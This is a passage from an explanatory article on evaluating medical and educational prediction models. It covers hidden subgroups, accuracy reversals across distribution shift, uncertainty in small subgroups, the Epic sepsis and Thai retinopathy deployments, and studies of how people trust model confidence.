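| Waterbirds | Birds on the unusual background | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 95.7% | 59.1% | 41.1% |
| Handwritten digits | The digit 8, mostly removed from the data | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

The clusters clearly showed a problem on Waterbirds and CelebA but made it look smaller than it was. In the CelebA training data, one cluster contained about 90% of the blond men, but they made up only 13% of that cluster. The rest were blond women, whom the model usually classified correctly.

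GEORGE can also train a second model to reduce the error on the worst cluster. On CelebA, this raised accuracy on the worst true subgroup from 41.1% to 52.4% and lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. But accuracy on the worst cluster rose to 71.8%, about 19 points higher than on the worst true subgroup, so a developer who judged the second model by the clusters would think it much safer than it was.

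The method also found an unlabelled subgroup in a collection of skin photographs. Many of the harmless lesions had a brightly coloured patch next to them, which made them easy to classify. In 60% of runs, GEORGE split the harmless lesions without a patch into two clusters. Doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose 77% of the lesions in one cluster and fewer than 7% in the other. The standard model also performed worse on the lesions that were hard for doctors to diagnose, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.872 for the subgroup that needed biopsies, compared with 0.956 overall.

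Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested a different discovery method in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. It combines features from a general-purpose image model with the predictions of the model under test. They added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. In the training data, each artefact appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of the images that showed an enlarged heart and on 40%, 30% or 20% of the others. In the test data, each appeared on half the images regardless of the diagnosis.

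The lines served as a recorded attribute and the tag as an unrecorded one. Grouping the test images by the lines missed a much larger accuracy gap caused by the tag. The discovery method, which had no record of either artefact, found subgroups with accuracies close to those of the true tag subgroups. This was a fairly easy test because the artefacts were the same kind of conspicuous cue every time.

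On chest X-rays without added artefacts, the method found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were near 90%. Grouping the same images by recorded attributes such as age, sex and other diseases revealed no subgroup with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, the method found a subgroup with 5% accuracy, made up of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions.

At 5% accuracy, the model was right about roughly 37 of these 738 lesions, so it must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. Its errors were mostly false alarms rather than missed cancers. Because the method uses the model's predictions to form subgroups, it can simply collect the images that the model flagged. In the earlier imagined ovarian clinic, the 368 patients rated high risk would also form a "subgroup" with 5% accuracy, even if they had nothing else in common. The skin lesions within each subgroup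 did tend to share a colour and size, so Bissoto and colleagues probably found more than a collection of false alarms. Still, comparing these subgroups with ones based on recorded attributes favours the method, because it can sort by prediction.

Tiny subgroups are much harder to discover. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy, which clusters maps of the parts of each image that influenced a prediction. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with ten in each minority group. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups. Sorting the maps by eye worked better, but it failed on a CelebA task like the one GEORGE had handled, where the maps grouped by background colour instead of gender.

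### When more accurate models do worse

If a developer can't find the weak subgroups, choosing the model with the highest average accuracy may seem safest, and there is good evidence for doing so. When researchers train many models on the same data, those that do better on unseen cases from familiar sources usually also do better on cases from new sources. Miller et al. described this pattern in 2021, and others call it "accuracy on the line". All the models may lose accuracy under the distribution shift, but their ranking stays roughly the same, so a hospital could choose one using data from elsewhere.

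Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can hide the opposite pattern. An invented example with three models shows how.

| | Accuracy on familiar data | On all new cases | On half the new cases | On the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 80% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Model F | 85% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
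| Model G | 90% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model G is the best on familiar data and on new cases overall, but the worst on the cases in the last column. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from 1 for a rising line to −1 for a falling one. Accuracy on familiar data has a correlation of 1 with accuracy on all the new cases and −1 with accuracy on those in the last column.

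To look for such subsets in real data, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, varying the type of network, starting point and training settings. They recorded which new cases each model got right and chose how many cases the subset should contain. An algorithm then gave every case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted the weights to make the correlation as low as possible, with a penalty if their total strayed from the chosen subset size. The weights ended up close to 0 or 1, and the cases with weights near 1 formed the subset.

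For chest X-rays, 1,800 models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000.

The researchers counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal and looked for the largest subset that had one.

| New cases | Number | Largest subset with a reversal | Share of new cases |
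|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The problem barely appeared in PACS, where researchers trained models on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on sketches. The correlation was 0.81 on all the sketches and was already about zero, rather than negative, when the subset included 60% of them.

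The 77% for chest X-rays is the size of the subset, not an error rate, and the models may still have done well on those images. In the example with Models E, F and G, every model is right at least 70% of the time on the cases where the order reverses. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. If the points lie equally close to a line, the correlation can be −0.60 whether the best model overall is ten percentage points behind the worst or half a point.

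The 55,000 selected images outnumber the other 16,433 by more than three to one, so a model that loses one point of accuracy on the selected images has to gain more than 3.3 points on the others to raise its overall accuracy. The positive correlation on all the images therefore came from large gains on less than a quarter of them.

The selected patients' common features are harder to identify. A recorded category for less common conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the subset, compared with 61% of all the new images. The subset also differed from the new images as a whole in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are too small for a doctor to tell whether a particular patient belonged to the subset. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the subsets of everyday photographs, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

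### Would any search find such a subset?

A search might find a reversal by luck, because there are so many ways to choose 55,000 images from 71,433. The reversal would then reflect the search algorithm more than the models. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks relevant to this objection.

Most importantly, the researchers chose the images using one set of models and measured the correlation on another. A subset that merely fitted chance features of the first set would not have had the same effect on the second. The two sets of models could still have been too alike, so the researchers ran a further test in which no family of networks appeared in both sets. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusions.

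Random subsets had a strong positive correlation, like the full data, so a smaller sample alone can't explain the reversal. This doesn't answer the objection about searching, because nobody searched for the random subsets. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone can't explain the reversal either. A reversal requires images that the weaker models get right more often than the stronger ones do.

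PACS is also useful evidence because the same algorithm found only a small subset of its sketches that reversed the usual pattern. The method can evidently find some reversal even in data that mostly follow that pattern, so a small subset is little cause for concern. A reversal is much harder to dismiss when the subset contains three quarters of the data and the reversal also appears on separate models.

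The researchers held out models but not images, so they showed that other models trained on the same data share the reversal. They did not show whether it would appear among future patients. A stronger test would define a subgroup by something a hospital records, such as a diagnosis, and measure the correlation on new patients who fit the definition.

The reversal also depends on how the models were trained. Models that interpret both images and text, which the researchers tested without further training, had strongly positive correlations on the selected subsets, including 0.94 for chest X-rays. The researchers don't take this as proof that such models are safer, because either all or none of the images were in the models' training data.

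Average accuracy remains a sensible way to choose a model for a whole population. But replacing a model with a more accurate one may not help every kind of patient, so a hospital should also look at the cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

### Gaps that aren't defects

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups, because some groups have more cases that are hard to predict. Lower accuracy in a subgroup therefore doesn't prove that the model is unfair to it.

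Suppose people with a low result on a blood test have a 5% chance of a disease, people with a high result have a 40% chance, and these chances are the same in two groups. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best model predicts "no disease" for everyone. That prediction is correct for 95% of people with a low result and 60% of people with a high one.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
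|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a low result | 80% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the best model | 88% | 70.5% |
| Accuracy of a model that predicts disease after a high result | 84% | 56.5% |

The best model is 17.5 points less accurate for Group 2 than for Group 1, and no other model that relies on this blood test could do better for either group. Forcing the two accuracies to be equal would add mistakes in Group 1 without helping anyone in Group 2.

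Pfohl and colleagues suggest a comparison that controls for such differences. The evaluator weights people in the whole population so that their mix of blood test results matches Group 2's, then calculates the weighted accuracy. For the best model, this is 70.5%, the same as its actual accuracy in Group 2, so the mix of results explains the gap.

But the comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. The model in the last row is wrong about 60% of people with a high result in every group. Its weighted accuracy is 56.5%, again the same as in Group 2, yet fixing the model would remove ten points of its 27.5-point gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reporting the ordinary subgroup figures as well. They also warn that both approaches can fail if the way people came to be included in the data was biased.

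One test of the method used US census survey data. When models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, differences in the recorded attributes accounted for much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. These differences generally didn't explain the variation when models predicted whether a person had public health insurance, and adding a person's group as an input improved those predictions for nearly every group.

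Controlling for other factors can also show which subgroup needs attention. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, adjusted for the links between race, age, breast density and type of abnormality. After this adjustment, neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but a miss was still more likely with architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape without an obvious lump. To reduce misses, a developer would do better to collect more examples of distortion than to balance the data by race.

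### Subgroups with very few cases

Subgroup figures are also much less certain than overall accuracy, because they rest on fewer cases. Delzer and Bender show that this affects how developers choose a model, which they usually do by comparing versions on a validation set separate from the training data and the final test. In most of the study's datasets, each minority group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

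One dataset consisted of tissue images from two hospitals. An ordinary model got 99.0% of the 200 validation images right. Two minority groups had only two images each. The model got both images wrong in one of these groups and every other image right, so its average accuracy across the four groups was 75.0%. On a test set with 1,700 images in each group, its average accuracy was 55.3%, and its accuracy in the worst group was 9.2%.

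Choosing the best of many versions of a model makes the problem worse. If a model is right half the time in a minority group, it has a one in four chance of getting both validation images right. Among ten such models that err independently, the chance that at least one gets both right is 94%. Delzer and Bender suspect that this kind of luck explains some strange results. For example, on one dataset, a method for protecting minority groups reached an average group accuracy of 61.3% with correct group labels and 64.2% with labels that contained mistakes.

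Twenty cases are better than two, but still very few. Suppose a model gets 18 of 20 cases in a subgroup right. The usual margin of error would give a range of 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this. With p for the measured accuracy, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a model is correct on 18 of 20 cases in a subgroup, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy is 70% to 97%. The model might be almost perfect for this subgroup or wrong nearly a third of the time.

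| Cases in the subgroup | Correct | 95% confidence interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 89% to 91% |

An evaluator who checks many small subgroups will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate in each of 15 subgroups, and the test includes 20 cases from each. The chance that it gets 15 or fewer right in a particular subgroup is about 4%, but the chance that this happens in at least one of the 15 is about 48%. An evaluator who reported only the worst subgroup would therefore often report an accuracy of 75% or less for a model with no weak subgroup. Testing the suspicious subgroup again on fresh cases would usually show whether the model is really less accurate there.

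*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that developers report confidence intervals for each subgroup and the rates at which the model correctly identifies positive and negative cases. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* states that the test data must record whatever defines the subgroups, such as patients' characteristics or the scanner. It also describes subgroup evaluation as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

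Evaluators can plan for this before they collect any data. To measure an accuracy of about 90% to within five percentage points, they need about 140 cases from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 2% of patients, a random sample would have to include about 7,000 people. Seeking out 140 patients from the subgroup is much cheaper, and evaluators can then give them a combined weight of 2% when calculating overall accuracy.

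## Systems in use and the people who rely on them

A hospital can test a model on enough patients from every subgroup and still have problems when staff start to use it. Two widely used medical systems each had a serious problem that their good published figures did not show. Evaluators could have found most of each problem before release by using a different measure.

### The first Epic sepsis model

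Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

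According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The area under the curve was only 0.63. The table shows the results when a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

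| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 93% for a model that never raises an alert. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it flagged correctly, so staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients, on average, to find one whose care an alert might have improved.

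Part of the gap between the two results comes from different definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital or its patients.

The timing of the scores matters even more. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The researchers calculated the area under the curve three times, using fewer of the scores each time.

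| Scores included | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The sepsis model did well once it had data on tests and treatments, but before then it was barely better than chance. The researchers concluded that it was probably detecting doctors' suspicions. A doctor who orders a blood culture to look for infection, for example, probably already suspects sepsis.

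Counting the sepsis cases that the Epic sepsis model missed would have given the clearest warning, provided the evaluator credited only alerts that came before doctors acted. A hospital could have done this with old records, without showing staff any alerts. Each hospital also needed to run its own test. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

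### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems just after each had introduced it. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits, 3.3% of which met the criteria for sepsis. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

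| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and largely fixed the timing problem. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the area under the curve fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

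The last row of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows a remaining weakness. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because they are unreliable. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining 69.9% of sepsis cases, or 42% of the total. Measuring the share of sepsis patients without a reliable score would have revealed this weakness before release.

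The thresholds also show why local testing matters. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases.

Even the 60% comes from a lenient way of counting. The study counted a case as caught if any score before sepsis began was high enough, and the typical patient at Michigan received 93 scores. Of the individual scores from the last four hours before sepsis, only 25% were above the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers evaluate such models only patient by patient. Nurses and doctors, however, have to respond to alerts one at a time. Across the four sites, they would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

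By August 2025, 95 health care organizations were using the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

### Eye photographs that the system rejected

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Google developed a system to detect the disease in photographs of the eye. Researchers tested it on patients from the United States and India before trying it in Thailand, which has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists.

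In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the system on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. It caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's graders caught 73%. The system's false alarm rate was about 4%.

These figures leave out 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs, or 15%, because the system, the local grader or both judged them too poor to grade. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warned that this may have made the system look better than it was.

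The 97% recall may also be too high, because an expert panel mainly checked photographs on which the system and the local grader disagreed, so it could miss errors that both had made. The panel also checked a random 5% of the photographs on which the two agreed, and found some of these shared errors. Applying the same error rate to all the unchecked photographs lowered the system's recall from 97% to 86% and the graders' from 73% to 61%. The system still found many more cases than the graders, but by this estimate it missed more than four times as many as the original figure implied.

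In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. MIT Technology Review described the results in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections caused more delays, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

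Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than grading it anyway, but only if the patient then sees a specialist. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy and the system rejects the photographs of 21. If it catches 97% of the other 79, it misses about two. If half of the 21 never see the specialist, about ten more go undiagnosed. Most of the undiagnosed patients are then people whose photographs were rejected, and the system's recall on gradable photographs doesn't include them.

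The share of cases the system left unanswered would have been a warning here, and the 2019 study had already published a version of that figure. But the study's photographs came from the existing screening programme, so only a trial in the clinics could show how often nurses would get a rejection while a patient waited.

### What happened after the Thai field study

Google's team began working with medical staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. A larger trial, which ran until March 2020, had encouraging results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine clinics. The system caught 91.4% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, while the specialists who reviewed every photograph as a safety measure caught 84.8%. The clinics referred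 31.5% of the patients to a specialist, some because of ungradable photographs or poor eyesight.

The system has since screened more than 600,000 people in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of photographs every three months and had eye doctors grade them. The final analysis covered 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Among gradable photographs, the system recognized 97.0% of severe cases. It rated the remaining four severe cases as moderate, which still led to a referral, so the researchers reported no missed severe cases.

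Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if none was good enough, but the system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs. The eye doctors considered 13.1% ungradable. The difference between age groups was much larger.

| Patients | Photographs | Rejected by the system |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or younger | 3,002 | 14.9% |
| Over 60 | 1,535 | 32.5% |

People over 60 made up a third of the patients but more than half of the rejections. The rejection rate for each age group makes this disparity obvious, but a developer who reported only accuracy on gradable photographs would hide it.

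The zero miss rate is also less certain than it sounds. The sample had only 146 severe cases, and by the rule of three, finding no misses among them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred about 22,200 people with severe disease, so a 2% miss rate would mean it had missed roughly 450 others. They also included only photographs on which all three doctors could agree, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

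### Missing outcomes and changed behaviour

Brant and colleagues needed doctors to grade a sample because routine records often don't show whether a prediction was right. At some of the Indian clinics, patients had a photograph and a computer grade but no full eye examination. If the system wrongly cleared someone there, nobody would know until the disease got worse or a later screening found it.

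The sepsis studies have a subtler version of this problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs were failing. If doctors and the model both missed a patient's sepsis, the study would therefore count the model's prediction of "no sepsis" as correct.

Alerts can also change which cases doctors record. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them, so its true recall is 60%. The table shows three ways doctors might respond.

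| | Doctors see no alerts | Doctors treat everyone flagged | Doctors also pay less attention to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients treated | 42 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Other patients treated | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Recorded sepsis cases | 70 | 88 | 70 |
| Recall according to the records | 60% | 68% | 86% |

The model is the same in every column. It looks best in the last one, where 30 patients with sepsis go untreated.

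Wong and colleagues recognized that alerts could inflate the measured accuracy, so they checked whether hospitals recorded more sepsis after introducing the new version. They found no significant change. This makes the middle column unlikely, but not the last one, where the number of recorded cases also stays at 70. Their stronger argument is that all four sites already used alerts from the old version, so switching versions probably changed doctors' behaviour less than introducing alerts for the first time would have.

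A successful intervention can make a good model look bad. If a school's model correctly identifies 100 pupils who would otherwise fail, and tutoring helps 30 of them pass, the records will show 30 false alarms.

The best way to avoid both problems is to run a model silently at first, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone. Wong and colleagues would have preferred this, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. A silent run still doesn't reveal cases that doctors miss, so someone also has to examine a random sample of patients whom neither the model nor the doctors flagged.

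### How people respond to accuracy and confidence

Whether a hidden risk does harm also depends on how much people rely on the model. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied this reliance in large randomized experiments with members of the public. They told participants how accurate a model was on held-out data and let them see how well it did in practice. They measured trust by asking participants about it and by counting how often participants changed their own predictions to match the model's.

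Both the stated and the observed accuracy of a model affected people's trust in it, and the effect of the stated figure could change once people had seen how the model performed. People can therefore partly correct for a misleading accuracy figure, but only if they find out when the model is wrong. A nurse who never learns what happened to a patient has little besides the stated figure to judge the model by.

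Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied how a model's confidence in each prediction, along with its stated and observed accuracy, affects people's trust. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarizes this line of work as finding that confidence had little effect on trust, while stated and observed accuracy had more. If that holds outside the laboratory, a high accuracy figure could lead people to accept predictions in which the model has low confidence.

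Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing a model's confidence helped people trust the right predictions but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with the model. This makes sense if people and the model find the same cases difficult. If a model is right on about 60% of the cases it is unsure about, passing them to a person who is also right on 60% of them does not improve accuracy, however well that person understands the model's confidence. To do better, the person needs information that the model lacks. The teachers in the earlier student study had no such information, since they looked at the same activity data as the model.

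*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* adjusts a calibrated model's displayed probabilities using prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities and weigh gains against losses. The adjustment improved people's decisions, which suggests that a correct probability isn't always the most useful one to show.

### Learning to correct an overconfident model

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for bad confidence scores. Each of their 200 participants saw 50 predictions from a simulated AI about which colour of dot was most common in an animation. The colours were equally common, so participants could judge whether the AI was "correct" only from its confidence. They found out immediately whether each judgment was right.

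One group had an overconfident AI whose confidence was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so the best strategy was to reject any answer with confidence below 75%. Another group's AI was more confident when it was wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
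| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people shown it never learned to use it well.

These conditions were far easier than those in a hospital or school. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants had plenty of errors to learn from, and they got immediate feedback. A perfect observer could also have used the AI's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time. In a blind spot, a model may have 95% confidence whether it is right or wrong, and then practice with the score would not help someone tell its correct predictions from its errors.

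People can also trust a model too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so if this figure held for these questions, participants would have scored much higher by copying its answers. Explanations of the answers made participants more confident but no more accurate; they answered 48.8% correctly.

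### What education researchers thought of warnings

Galici and colleagues asked whether teachers would welcome warnings that a model's confident prediction might be wrong. They emailed a questionnaire to 1,721 people who had recently published at education technology conferences, and 112 replied. Most were academics, and about a fifth had never taught or assisted on a course.

The questionnaire first showed an imagined system that predicted only whether each student would pass or fail. The researchers deliberately kept it crude to make respondents think critically, and 73% said they would not trust its predictions in their classroom. The next version added alerts and explanations for cases where the model might be confidently wrong about a student. Respondents then agreed or disagreed with statements about how their views had changed.

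| Statement about the version with warnings | Answer counted as an improvement | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| I feel more assisted | Agree | 82% |
| I feel more successful in using the predictions | Agree | 61% |
| I trust the predictions less | Disagree | 79% |
| I am less confident about using them | Disagree | 77% |
| I see them as less transparent | Disagree | 71% |

Galici and colleagues conclude that warnings increased trust, confidence, transparency and the feeling of assistance. The evidence for the first three is weak because of how they worded the statements. Someone whose trust hadn't changed would disagree with "I trust the predictions less", and the questionnaire offered no neutral answer. The 79% therefore includes an unknown number of people whose trust stayed the same. Only the first two rows are direct evidence of an improvement.

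One question seems to have been worded the same way before and after the warnings. Before them, 68% said they would not rely on the model as much as on a colleague's recommendation. Afterwards, 62% said so, a difference of only seven people.

Without a control group, it is also unclear whether the warnings made the difference. The second version gave more information about each student, which one respondent named as its main advantage. A group shown the same information without any mention of errors might have liked it just as much. The low response rate adds to the doubt, since people interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

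The imagined warnings may also have been better than any a real system could give. Galici and colleagues doubted that a second model could reliably detect confident errors. If only one alert in five were right, teachers might start to ignore them, as hospital staff may do with sepsis alerts.

Even a real increase in trust would not show that teachers make better decisions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) tested the effect of telling people about a model's limitations and found that their trust in its predictions correlated strongly (0.87) with their estimate of its accuracy. If warnings lead teachers to overestimate a model's accuracy, the teachers may stop checking students who have no alert, including some the model is confidently wrong about.

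A proper test would use past students whose results are known. The researchers would randomly assign teachers to see the predictions with warnings, the predictions with the same extra information but no warnings, or the predictions alone. They would then count how many failing students each group chose to help and how many passing students it flagged unnecessarily. They would separately count the confident errors that had no warning.
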